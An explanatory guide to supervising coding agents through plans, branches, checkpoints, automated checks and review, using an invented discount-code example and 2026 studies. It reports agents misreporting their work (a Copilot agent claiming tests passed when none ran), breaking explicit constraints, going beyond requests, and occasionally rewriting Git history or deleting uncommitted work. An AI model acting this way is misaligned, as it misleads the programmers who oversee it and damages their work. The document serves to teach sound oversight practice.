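# Supervising coding agents: plans, checkpoints, review, discarded attempts and squash merges

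## From task to merged change: the basic steps

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it determines that a programming task is done. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, the agent produces a change to the code, and the programmer decides whether to make the change part of the software. Supervising a coding agent means having good grounds for that decision and being able to restore the earlier state of the code if the programmer rejects the change. Most of the methods for this come from version control, the older practice of recording successive states of a project's files so that people can compare them or return to any of them.

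### How a coding agent works

The programmer Simon Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, describes an agent as software that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, and a coding agent as one whose tools include running code. A tool is a function, such as opening a file or executing a command, that the model can use through the software around it, called the harness. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the output to the model's next input. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user asks Claude Code to fix failing tests. It might run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and replies to the user.

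The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. It holds the conversation so far, the files the agent has read, the output of its commands and any standing instructions. The model keeps nothing between steps, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation each time, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. When a long task fills the window, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which can omit detailed instructions from early in the session. Even before then, a model may make more mistakes as its window fills, according to Anthropic's *Best practices*.

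### Version-control terms

Git is the dominant version-control program, and GitHub is the most popular website for hosting Git projects. A repository is a project's folder together with the recorded history of its files. A commit is one saved state in that history, with an author, a date, a short message and a pointer to the commit before it. A diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes.

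A branch is a line of commits that people can extend without affecting any other branch. Git stores a branch as a movable pointer to a commit. Creating one means writing 41 bytes to a file, according to Git's documentation, so giving every piece of work its own branch takes almost no time or disk space. The main branch is the shared version of the code from which a team builds and releases its software. Merging a branch applies its changes to another branch, usually the main one. A pull request proposes a merge and shows the branch's diff, its check results and a discussion.

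*Continuous Integration* (Martin Fowler, 2024) defines continuous integration (CI) as a practice in which every member of a team merges work into the shared code at least daily, and an automated build with tests verifies each merge. Many programmers use the term only for the automated part. GitHub's glossary also uses it this way, defining CI as a process that builds and tests the code whenever someone commits a change.

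Git records files but not the environment, which is everything outside the tracked files that affects how code runs, such as installed packages, databases, services and settings.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a small online shop in Chicago issues discount codes that never expire. The shop wants each code to expire at the end of a day that its staff choose. This requires a new column in the database table of discount codes to store the last valid day, a change to the checkout program so that it refuses expired codes, and tests for the new behaviour.

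A programmer gives this task to a coding agent. An attempt is one run of an agent from a starting state to a proposed change, and this task takes two. The programmer throws away attempt A and accepts attempt B.

### From plan to review

The agent first reads the code without editing it and writes a plan of what it intends to change, which the programmer corrects or approves. In Fred Hutch's *Agentic Git Flow*, a scientist's account of working with agents at the Seattle cancer research centre, the plan becomes a GitHub issue (a task description stored with the project), and a new agent session carries it out. By approving a plan, the programmer agrees only that the change is the right one to make. The programmer must still decide whether the finished code makes that change, and UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, slides from a 2026 course, advises students to name the evidence for this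 before any diff exists. For attempt A, the agent proposes the column, the checkout rule and a few tests. The plan does not mention time zones, but the programmer does not notice the omission and approves it.

The agent then gets its own branch, starting from the latest commit on the main branch. The guide *Git Workflow with Code Agents* recommends one branch per task and no direct commits by agents to the main branch. A team can enforce the second rule by protecting the main branch on GitHub, so that changes need a pull request with passing checks and an approving review. Agents that run at the same time also need separate directories, which Git calls worktrees, because otherwise they edit the same copies of the files. Copilot cloud agent works in a temporary environment on GitHub's side instead of on the programmer's computer, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*.

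While it works, the agent saves checkpoints, from which a person can later restore the files, the conversation or both. Nobody else depends on the branch, so committing unfinished code there does no harm. In attempt A, the agent makes four checkpoint commits, which contain a script that adds the database column, a new function that works out when a day ends, the checkout rule, and the tests. The agent also runs the script, which adds the column to the database on the programmer's computer. No commit contains that change, and Claude Code's built-in checkpoints would not have captured it either, because they cover only changes to files.

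The next step is to run automated checks, such as tests, type checks, style checks and review programs. The agent runs some of them during its session. The CI service runs them again on another machine, because the code may depend on something that only the first machine has. By default, GitHub doesn't run automated jobs on a Copilot pull request until someone has inspected the changes and clicked a button, since those jobs can have access to passwords and keys. Attempt A passes every check.

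Then a person reads the diff. Copilot used to require a pull request for this, but since March 2026 users have been able to read the full diff on a branch before opening one, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). Codex's review screen shows every uncommitted change in the repository, which may include the reviewer's own edits as well as the agent's.

In attempt A's diff, the programmer notices a new function that calculates the end of a day, which the shop's codebase already had. The old function uses Chicago time, but the agent's version uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is six hours ahead of Chicago in winter. A code valid through 30 November would stop working at six that evening in Chicago. The tests still pass because the agent wrote them to assume UTC too. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*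 warns reviewers about both kinds of fault: helper functions that duplicate existing ones, and code that compiles and passes every test but is still wrong.

### The four verdicts

A review ends in one of four verdicts:

- **Accept:** the programmer merges the change as it stands.
- **Edit by hand:** the programmer fixes the code personally. On GitHub this can mean adding commits directly to the agent's branch, an option that GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* mentions alongside asking the agent for changes.
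- **Send back:** the programmer gives the agent a further instruction in the same session so that it corrects its own work. In Codex a reviewer can attach comments to particular lines of the diff and then tell the agent to address them.
- **Discard:** the programmer throws the attempt away. Having an agent then do the task again from an earlier state is called regenerating.

A programmer can accept some of an agent's changes and reject others. OpenAI's *Review*, the manual page for the Codex review screen, describes controls that keep or revert the entire diff, one file, or one block of changed lines. For example, a programmer could keep the agent's tests and discard the rest.

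Attempt A is not acceptable as it stands, but any of the other verdicts would be defensible. The programmer could delete the new function, call the old one and rewrite the tests. One clear instruction would probably get the agent to do the same. But the programmer decides that the wrong assumption has spread through so much of the code and tests that starting over would take less work, and discards the attempt.

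Attempt B begins in a new session, on a new branch, from the same commit on the main branch. The task description now names the existing date function and specifies that days end at midnight in Chicago. The agent makes five checkpoint commits this time. The extra one adds a test that tries a code at 11:59 p.m. Chicago time and again at midnight. The checks pass, and the programmer reads the diff, finds nothing to change, and accepts the attempt.

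### Merge and clean-up

The programmer opens a pull request for attempt B and completes it with a squash merge, which puts all of the branch's changes on the main branch as one new commit. The programmer then deletes the branch, along with its worktree if it had one. Little is lost, because GitHub keeps the pull request with its comments and commits.

A discarded attempt needs cleaning up before the next one starts. Deleting attempt A's branch removes its four commits, though the programmer can often recover them for a while from Git's internal log. Switching back to the main branch returns the tracked files to the state of the last commit there. But the database column remains, and unless the programmer removes it too, attempt B's script will try to add a column that already exists.

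### Why the steps matter more with agents

Human programmers follow much the same sequence. GitHub's standard guide for collaborators lists the steps as branch, commits, pull request, checks, review comments, merge and deletion of the branch. Each step matters more when an agent writes the code.

One reason to use separate branches is that agents can produce changes faster than a team can review them. When people write changes by hand, they usually spend longer on each one than a colleague spends reading it, so reviewers can keep up. But one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch, as GitHub points out in its advice to reviewers. Separate branches keep the resulting changes out of the shared code until someone has read them.

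An agent may also have no memory of what it wrote. A colleague can usually explain a month later why a function uses UTC, but a new agent session starts without the earlier conversation, and the agent cannot recognise its own work. UT Austin's slides warn that it may start by calling the existing code a mess and offering to rewrite it, even though an earlier session of the same agent wrote that code. Claude Code saves some notes between sessions and lets users reopen old sessions, and Copilot has an optional store of details about a repository. None of these features guarantees that the reason for a particular decision survives, so plans, commit messages and pull requests have to record it.

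The agent's account of its work can also be wrong. Agents normally end a session with a summary, and a busy programmer will be tempted to read it and skip the diff. The software vendor Explyt describes an April 2026 case involving a Microsoft extension for a code editor. A Copilot agent asked a test program to run tests under a name that matched none. The program ran nothing and returned the exit code for success, and the agent told its user that all tests had passed. The maintainers traced the fault to the extension's testing tool, which did not distinguish between all tests passing and no tests running, and fixed it there.

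An agent can mislead in this way without intending to. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* therefore sets intent aside and asks whether a user who read only the agent's prose would form a false picture even though the correct one was in the agent's own outputs or reasoning. It distinguishes between reports that express certainty about something the agent could not verify, reports that leave out errors, and reports that claim work the agent did not do. Anthropic found its Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

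The usual advice is to treat the diff as the authoritative record of what changed, and to ask the agent for evidence of success, such as the command it ran and its output. In attempt A, that evidence would not have revealed the time zone error, because the tests ran and passed. The programmer found the error by reading the code.

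## Approving a plan before the agent writes code

In attempt A, the programmer found the time zone error only after the agent had written the code and the tests around it. By reviewing a plan first, the programmer can find such a mistake earlier, when correcting it means changing a sentence. Many coding agents therefore have a planning mode, in which the agent makes no edits until the programmer approves the plan.

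### How a planning mode works

The code editor Cursor has a typical plan mode. According to its manual page, *Plan Mode*, the agent asks clarifying questions, searches the codebase for relevant material and writes a plan. The programmer can edit the plan through the chat or as a text file, then clicks a button to start the work. Smith writes in *Introducing Plan Mode* that the plan contains file paths, references to existing code and a to-do list.

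In Claude Code, the agent can read files and run shell commands to explore while it plans. When the plan is ready, according to Anthropic's documentation, the programmer has three choices: approve it and let the agent work without routine prompts, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. Shift+Tab, the shortcut for switching modes, approves the plan if pressed while these choices are on the screen.

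Coding agents differ in what stops them from editing before the plan is approved. When the programmer Armin Ronacher inspected Claude Code for *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the editing tools were still available during planning, and Claude Code relied only on reminders in the prompt to keep the model from using them. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now blocks edits until the programmer approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the programmer has made it possible to bypass permission checks. Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026), in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, explain that Google's agent can use only some of its tools while it plans.

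### A plan for the discount codes

The plan that the programmer approved for attempt A was too brief to review properly. A fuller plan for the same faulty change might have looked like this:

1. Write a script that adds a "last valid day" column to the table of discount codes, and run it on the local database.
2. Write a new function that returns the end of a given day in UTC.
3. Change the checkout program so that it refuses a code after that time.
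4. Add tests for one valid code and one expired code.
5. Leave codes that the shop has already issued unchanged.

Step 2 would have exposed the error. Anyone who knows the shop is in Chicago can see that UTC is wrong, and someone familiar with the codebase would also notice that it already has such a function. Step 4 would have helped only if it had specified Chicago clock times, as the extra test in attempt B does.

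### Specifications and permissions

A specification states what the software must do and how to check that it does, for example "a code works until midnight in Chicago on its last valid day." A plan describes how the agent will change the code to meet the specification, for example "call the existing date function from the checkout program." For large features, Anthropic suggests having the agent interview the programmer and write a specification for a new session to carry out. It recommends that the specification name the files involved, state what is out of scope and end with a test of the whole feature.

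In practice, specifications often include implementation details. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 active public repositories for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. Most interviewees who had built specification tools kept implementation details out of their specifications, but most users of such tools included them. The researchers estimate that 77.6% of specification files contain such details, based on a sample of 1,000 documents classified by a language model. These details can give the agent knowledge it lacks, but they also make a specification go out of date sooner, because programmers often rename functions or replace libraries without changing what the software does.

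Approving a plan is also different from giving permission to run a command. Step 1 above includes running a script that alters a database, and Git cannot undo that change. Whether Claude Code asks for permission before running the script depends on the permission mode the programmer selects. In manual mode, it asks before most commands. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews commands and blocks those that look risky. A programmer who approves the plan and chooses auto mode may therefore never be asked separately for permission to run the script.

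### What goes wrong in real sessions

The case for approving plans assumes that the agent's wrong intentions show in the plan, that they are easier to fix there than in code, and that the agent then follows the plan. Records of real sessions help test these assumptions because they show which mistakes a plan would have to prevent.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these, 14,789 came from chat histories that developers exported with SpecStory and published on GitHub between September 2024 and April 2026. The other 5,785 were terminal sessions from the SWE-chat dataset.

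The researchers counted an episode of misalignment only where a developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it discarded candidates that the quotations did not support, such as those where it had criticised an agent for something the developer never complained about. This left 16,118 episodes.

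Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. Annotators also rated how completely the model had found the episodes in 30 sessions, giving an average score of 1.77 out of 2. The labels are less reliable. GPT-5.4 chose the same label as the experts 82% of the time on average, but only 72% of the time for the cause of an episode.

The table shows the seven kinds of failure. Their percentages add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. The last column is inferred from the definitions, because the study did not compare sessions with and without plans.

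| Kind of failure | Share of episodes | Could a reviewer catch it in a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Only if the plan already conflicts with the constraint |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Often, if the plan is specific |
| Reporting its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | No, because the report comes after the work |
| Writing faulty code | 17.82% | Seldom, apart from errors of design |
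| Misdiagnosing the project or the problem | 11.56% | Sometimes, if the reviewer knows the code |
| Going beyond the request | 10.20% | Yes, if the plan includes the extra work |
| Running malformed commands | 2.87% | No |

These are shares of visible failures, so they do not mean that agents break a constraint in 38% of sessions. The developers also chose to make their logs public, so they may not be typical. When a developer fixes a bug without mentioning it, the chat has no record of it, so the study probably undercounts faulty code compared with broken constraints, which people tend to complain about.

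### Do wrong intentions show in a plan?

A plan should help most in episodes where the agent misreads the developer's intent. In 44.10% of them, the developer had left something important out of the prompt and the agent filled the gap with a plausible guess. One developer asked for pagination, got a page that scrolled endlessly, and had to ask how to reach the next page. The words "infinite scroll" in a plan would have revealed the misunderstanding. By the study's percentages, such gaps account for about 12% of all episodes.

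However, a plan can have the same gap as the prompt. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) tested three models on tasks whose full requirements they had to work out from their surroundings. Making them plan first never raised the share of tasks they completed in full. One model stayed at 3.1%, while the others fell from 21.9% to 17.2% and from 25.0% to 21.9%. The agents often stopped exploring too early and wrote plans that covered only part of the task. No person reviewed these plans, and a good reviewer might have noticed some of the omissions. But a requirement missing from both the prompt and the plan is hard to notice, as the programmer found with attempt A.

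Reviewers also have to read the plan. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 people did one spreadsheet task with a planning mode and another without it. Only 10 of them changed the first plan the agent proposed.

The same people were much more willing to answer questions. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and 44% of the requirements they expressed in planning mode came from those answers. They expressed only 14% after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, compared with 41% when people worked without a plan. For the discount codes, asking the programmer directly which time zone the shop uses would probably have worked better than including a line in a plan that the programmer might skim.

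In four projects described in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), the first formal reviews flagged 15 of 20 artefacts as having a problem serious enough to block the work. Some of these reported problems may have been false alarms.

### Is a mistake cheaper to fix in a plan?

Changing "UTC" to "Chicago time" in step 2 takes a few seconds, whereas in attempt A the same mistake meant discarding the whole attempt. But the programmer has to read a plan for every task, including tasks the agent would have got right anyway. If reading a plan takes five minutes and catching a mistake saves an hour, the programmer has to catch a mistake in more than one task in twelve to save time overall.

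Kumar and colleagues found that with a plan, people needed fewer turns to refine the spreadsheet (1.4 against 2.2 on average), and the agent generated about 11,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) instead of 17,000. But the tasks took longer, at 10.4 minutes against 8.8, and the finished spreadsheets were about the same. Participants still preferred the planning mode on most questions about creativity and collaboration. The benefit may be larger for software than for a short spreadsheet task, because a wrong assumption in software can spread through many files.

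There is less evidence on the extra tokens and time that planning requires in programming. One team, whose Reddit post Agarwal and colleagues collected, found that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long, but the team could not prove that the code improved. Planning also moves some of the checking from the reviewer to the person who starts the task.

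Developers can usually recover from the mistakes that a plan prevents. Tang and colleagues found that 90.50% of episodes only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust. Just 11 of the 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting Git history and deleting uncommitted work.

### Does the agent follow the plan?

An agent may not follow a plan even after the developer approves it. A plan is one more set of instructions, and the most common failure in the study of real sessions was the agent breaking constraints that the developer had stated outright. One developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of the broken constraints to the agent simply not following an instruction it had clearly received.

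The problem appeared in 49.49% of episodes in terminal sessions and 32.26% of those in code editors. Its share also grew between February 2025 and April 2026, though the overall rate of misalignment per user message fell. The study cannot show how often agents obey constraints, because users don't complain when an agent complies. But the failures are common enough that a programmer should compare the finished diff with the plan. Anthropic suggests having a second agent do this, one that has not seen the first agent's reasoning.

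Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured compliance directly in 21,120 runs of a research agent with four language models. The standard plan for fixing a bug had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 1 with the formula

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

where PPC is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, POC is the share that it carried out in the right order, and PPF falls below 1 when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has completed two of the four phases in order. It scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1 on the three measures, and about 0.63 overall.

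Compliance varied by model. Some skipped the reproduction phase, and others added tests the plan did not mention. All four models fixed fewer bugs when the researchers removed the plan, but a plan missing an important phase did more harm than having no plan. Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate. The plans were general procedures, though, so an agent could complete all four phases in order and still use the wrong time zone.

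Task-specific plans can also improve results. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran a fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 500 real software issues. It solved 42.8% with no plan, 48.2% with its own plan, and 57.8% with a plan from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. These gains suggest that the agent used the plans, although some of the improvement may have come from the extra exploration that planning allowed. *SpecFirst* (2026) also found higher test pass rates, for every model it tried, when one agent wrote a specification of the program's behaviour before another wrote the code.

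None of these experiments compared coding agents working from a programmer-approved plan with agents working directly. In the coding experiments, no person approved the plan, and Kumar and colleagues' participants made spreadsheets. Smith reports that planning significantly improved the code at Cursor, but gives no data.

### When a plan comes too early

The main objection to planning is that developers often discover what they want by seeing code. Tang and colleagues note that developers rarely specify a task completely at the start and often change direction when they see what the agent produces. Seven of the 24 people in the spreadsheet experiment said working without a plan made it easier or quicker to refine the result. One liked being able to "change your mind on the fly."

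Planning a small change can waste effort. Anthropic advises skipping the plan if you could describe the diff in one sentence, and most of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues studied used specifications selectively, commonly skipping them for small tasks, bug fixes and one-off scripts. When a feature was large and they had only a vague idea of how it should work, some of the interviewees built a prototype first. A programmer can look at the rough version, decide what to change, and then ask for a plan.

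It also isn't always obvious which changes are small. The discount-code task fits in one sentence: let staff set an expiry date, and refuse expired codes at checkout. It therefore needs no plan by Anthropic's one-sentence test. But it changes several files, which is a reason to plan under the same guidance, and the mistake in attempt A was in a detail that the sentence leaves out.

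## Checkpoints: saving files and conversations while the agent works

Approving a plan did not prevent the time zone error in attempt A. If an agent makes a mistake while editing, a checkpoint lets the programmer return to the state before it. A checkpoint can be an ordinary commit on the agent's branch, the tool's own copy of the files, or a point in the conversation from which the programmer can start again. Many tools offer file copies and conversation points in the same menu, so it is easy to forget that they save different things.

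### Commits on the agent's branch

To make a checkpoint with Git, the programmer or the agent selects the changed files with `git add` and records them with `git commit`. This works for changes made by the agent, the programmer or a shell command. Git normally leaves out anything on the project's ignore list, which often includes installed packages, passwords and local data.

To go back, the programmer can run `git reset --hard` with the identifier of an earlier commit. The branch then points to that commit, and the tracked files match it. Git overwrites uncommitted changes to those files but leaves untracked files alone. The branch no longer contains the later commits, so a programmer who might want them should first create a second branch that points to them. Commits last as long as some branch contains them, usually until the clean-up after the squash merge.

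The drawback is that someone has to remember to commit. Still, a Cursor user in Noam_Kleiner's forum thread *First class support for temporary changes* recommends committing after every step, because the editor's own checkpoints sometimes undo only some of the changes. Users of OpenAI's Codex had little choice but to commit in April 2026. Vaughan (2026), in *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI*, reports that the command-line version then had no production-ready undo, and that an experimental one had caused more problems than it solved.

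Uncommitted work is also easier to lose. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Dmitry_Razumovskiy reported that all uncommitted changes vanished during an agent session. Cursor's staff replied that this looked like a bug unrelated to checkpoints, and that the changes should still be in Git's stash, where Git keeps changes that someone has set aside.

### File snapshots that the tool keeps

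Claude Code makes a checkpoint for every prompt and tracks the changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools. To go back, the user types `/rewind`, selects an earlier prompt and chooses to restore the code, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic, the program keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last snapshot.

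Claude Code's snapshots do not cover files that shell commands change, so `/rewind` will not undo a command that reformats fifty files. They also usually omit the programmer's own edits and those of subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. Checkpoints in the Cursor editor likewise track only the agent's changes. In Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, a checkpoint restores the affected files and the chat but does not reverse completed terminal commands, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*.

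Cline, an open-source coding agent, records the state of the project folder instead of a list of edits. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a hidden Git repository, separate from the project's own, where Cline commits the current files after every tool use, including every shell command. Each snapshot therefore includes changes that shell commands made and files that the project's own repository does not track. The user can compare any snapshot with the current files before restoring it, and the snapshots remain after the editor closes.

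Google's Gemini CLI also uses a hidden repository, but checkpointing is off by default. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, when the user approves an edit, the program saves the project's files, the conversation and the edit before making it. The `/restore` command brings back the files and the conversation and proposes the same edit again, so the user can run it, change it or ignore it.

Restoring a saved copy of the whole folder can erase the programmer's own work. In May 2026, rewinding in GitHub's Copilot CLI reverted manual edits and deleted new files along with everything the agent had done. By September, a GitHub page described a version that restores only files Copilot changed and skips any that the user has edited since. It also skips files over 10 MB and saves no file changes for a turn that alters more than 500 files. The page still carries a warning that describes the old behaviour,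 so it is safest to commit before rewinding.

Even frequent snapshots can miss important files. In *Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint*, a Cursor user describes losing a data folder that Git ignored. No diff showed the loss, and the tests kept running because the software rebuilt a plausible skeleton of the folder. The oldest backup on the computer was made five hours after the deletion.

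### Points in the conversation

The harness rewinds the conversation by leaving all later messages out of the model's next input, so the model continues from the chosen point without them. Claude Code and Copilot CLI also put the selected prompt back in the input box so that the user can reword it.

Tools handle the later messages differently. Copilot CLI removes them from the session. The open-source agent OpenCode hides them at first and removes them from the active history only when the user sends a new prompt. Amazon's Kiro starts a new conversation from the earlier turn. Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind* calls this a fork and distinguishes it from restoring files. Claude Code can also branch a session this way and leave the original intact.

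The points a user can rewind to may not last as long as the conversation. Claude Code can still rewind a session after the user closes and resumes it. But a user of Cursor's command-line agent reports in *Rewind doesn't work when opening old chats in CLI* that the agent lost the rewind history whenever they closed a chat.

### What each kind restores

None of these checkpoints reliably covers the environment. Replit, a website where people build and host software, comes closer because it runs the environment itself. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* lists packages and database contents among the things a checkpoint saves. But a rollback restores the development database only if the user selects that option, and restoring the live database is a separate procedure.

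| Checkpoint | Tracked files | Untracked files | Conversation | Packages | Database | Outside services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git commit | Yes | No | No | No, only the list of required packages | No | No |
| Claude Code file snapshot | Those changed with its editing tools | Those changed with its editing tools | Separate option | No | No | No |
| Cline file snapshot | Yes | Yes | Separate option | Possibly, if inside the project folder | Possibly, if it is a file in the project folder | No |
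| Conversation point | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Replit checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Development database, if selected | No |

This could cause trouble in Attempt A. Suppose the agent ran the database script after the third of its four commits, to try out the checkout rule. The programmer later resets the branch to the second commit, which has the script and the date function but not the checkout rule.

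The files are now as they were before the script ran, but the database still has the column, so the code does not match the database. The programmer has to remove the column separately or restore a machine snapshot, a saved copy of the whole environment.

Claude Code's `/rewind` might not be able to return the files to that point, because it saves a checkpoint only once per prompt. If the programmer approved the plan and sent nothing more until the agent finished, there is no checkpoint between the approval and the end of the work.

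Cline's manual claims that mistakes do almost no harm when checkpoints are used, and it recommends checkpoints as a safety net for approving edits and commands automatically. That advice is reasonable for edits to project files but bad for commands that change a database or send an email.

### When the files and the conversation disagree

If the programmer restores only the files, the conversation still contains the agent's edits and its reports of making them. In attempt A, if the programmer restored only the files to the second commit, the agent would proceed as though the checkout rule still existed, and might write tests for code that is no longer there. It would discover the change if it reread the files, but it may have no reason to. Google's *Rewind* warns users that they may need to tell the model about the change.

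If the programmer rewinds only the conversation, the edits remain but the agent has no record of making them. It might write a second date function or treat the faulty one as an established part of the shop's code and build on it.

Cline recommends restoring only the files when the discussion was productive but the code broke something, and only the conversation when the code is good but the discussion went off track. When the agent has misunderstood the request, Cline recommends restoring both and rephrasing the request.

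*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an agent can rewind itself. GPT-5.4 attempted 82 long engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, an automatic checker told it the first requirement it had not met. The agent could then return to an earlier checkpoint of its choice, taking a note on what it had learned from the failed attempt.

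| What the agent could do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Rewind files and conversation, with a note | 87.8% |
| Rewind only the files, with a note | 65.9% |
| Rewind only the conversation, with a note | 43.9% |
| Rewind files and conversation, without a note | 51.2% |

Rewinding only the conversation was much worse than never rewinding, probably because the files still contained changes the agent could not remember making. Rewinding only the files gained only three tasks, which could be chance. The note mattered about as much as keeping the files and conversation in sync, since an agent that forgets a failed attempt may repeat it. The agent decided when to rewind in these experiments, so the percentages may not apply when a programmer decides. But the programmer can supply the same kind of note by adding a sentence about what went wrong to the restored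 prompt.

### What counts as a safe restore

Restoring matching versions of the files and conversation is not enough if the agent has already acted outside them. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval, and authorises payment to supplier R. Then it restores the checkpoint to consider supplier L. Judging by the restored files alone, the agent might request approval again or pay L as well.

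Their solution relies on a record of past actions that the agent cannot alter and that a restore does not erase. Before allowing a restore, a trusted program uses this record to work out how the task could continue. It looks for two sets: B, which contains complete sequences of tool calls labelled with the results they achieve, and L, which contains the partial sequences that the program will allow along the way. The restore is safe if B is not empty and these four conditions hold:

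1. B covers every result that the task still requires, and all its sequences follow the restored workflow. A required result can disappear only if the agent has already achieved it or the person or body that required it agrees to drop it.
2. Every sequence in L obeys the rules when added to the authorisations already on record.
3. Every sequence in L is the beginning of a sequence in B, so the agent can always finish.
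4. For every sequence z in L and every result o that is still possible after z, B contains a sequence that begins with z and achieves o.

The fourth condition can fail even when each result is safe by itself. Suppose a team wants to keep two ways of releasing software. A normal release needs approval and then deployment, while an emergency release needs deployment and then a report. The rules forbid any other order. If the agent deploys first, a normal release can no longer get approval in time. If the trusted program stops the agent from deploying first, an emergency release becomes impossible. No set of rules keeps both options open, so the program must reject the change.

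To find the safe sequences, the program starts with every complete sequence that the rules allow. It removes any that passes through a point where a result that is still possible leaves no permitted way to finish. Each removal can create another such point, so the program repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining sequences are the largest safe set. If none remain, the program produces a proof that the restore cannot be done safely. Zheng and colleagues formalised the checker in the proof assistant Lean.

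They allow a restore either to replace the current work with the saved version or to keep both active. In both cases, a repeated request for something the agent has already done reuses the earlier authorisation. In the discount-code example, the program could recognise a second run of the database script as the same action and return the earlier result instead of adding the column again. A safe restore in this sense takes account of the column while leaving it in place.

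The guarantee applies only if every relevant tool call goes through the trusted program and that program can identify which calls refer to the same action. A coding agent with unrestricted shell access could change a database without the program recording it.

### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints let the programmer return to just before a mistake and keep the good work before it. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, had to repair an astronomy library, then build a catalogue of image files without altering six deliberately damaged ones. It repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files.

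When the agent could only continue, its recreated versions of damaged files did not match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements. When it had to start over after each failure, it lost its repairs and did not finish in 26 restarts. With checkpoints, it returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs, corrected the setting and met all ten requirements.

Saving more often also has drawbacks. Cline warns that its snapshots can take up a lot of storage and slow the agent down in very large repositories. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* says that checkpoints are off by default in the Hermes agent because most users never roll back and the stored copies accumulate.

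A long list of checkpoints also helps little if the programmer can't tell which ones contain working code. A timer might save the code halfway through a change, when the agent has renamed a function in one file but not in the others that call it. Anyone who returns to that checkpoint has to work out whether the program fails because of the original mistake or because the edit was unfinished.

If the code passed its tests at a checkpoint and later fails them in the same environment, the cause is usually in the changes made since that checkpoint. The programmer can return to the checkpoint without repairing the code first. With twelve untested checkpoints, finding the first bad one can take four rounds of testing, even if the programmer halves the range each time. Replit makes some checkpoints after testing a change and others before trying to fix a critical error.

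It makes sense to let the tool take snapshots without limit, and to commit whenever the tests pass and before running any command that could change many files. The commit message can record which tests ran.

A commit that passes every test can still be the wrong one to return to. Attempt A's fourth commit passes every test, but the second commit introduced the time zone error, so only the first is free of it.

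## Automated checks before a person looks

Automated checks are worth running before anyone reads the diff, because they take little effort and reject many bad attempts. But as attempt A showed, a pass can be weak evidence that the code is correct, especially when the task is hard or the agent wrote the tests itself.

### What each check can detect

The quickest checks run first. A formatter rewrites code in a standard layout, and a type checker looks for mismatches, such as text passed to a function that takes a date. In Claude Code, a programmer can set up a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point whether or not the model calls it. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* recommends one hook that formats the code after every edit and another that runs checks when the agent stops. Neither hook would have helped with attempt A. The shop's old date function and the agent's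 new one both take a day and return a moment in time, so code that calls either passes the type check.

The agent also runs tests as it works. Anthropic says the most valuable tip in its collection is to give the agent a way to check its own work. Existing tests can show that a change has broken something that used to work, such as checkout accepting codes without an expiry date. New tests written by the agent depend on its understanding of the task. In attempt A, the agent assumed UTC in both the code and the tests, so the tests could not show whether that assumption was right.

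The CI service then repeats the tests on a clean machine. If the agent had added the database column by typing a command, without committing a script for it, the tests would have passed on the programmer's computer and failed on the clean machine. Attempt A's first commit includes the script, so the tests pass on both. The CI service also runs the tests specified in the project's configuration, which protects against cases like the Copilot session in which the agent ran no tests and reported success.

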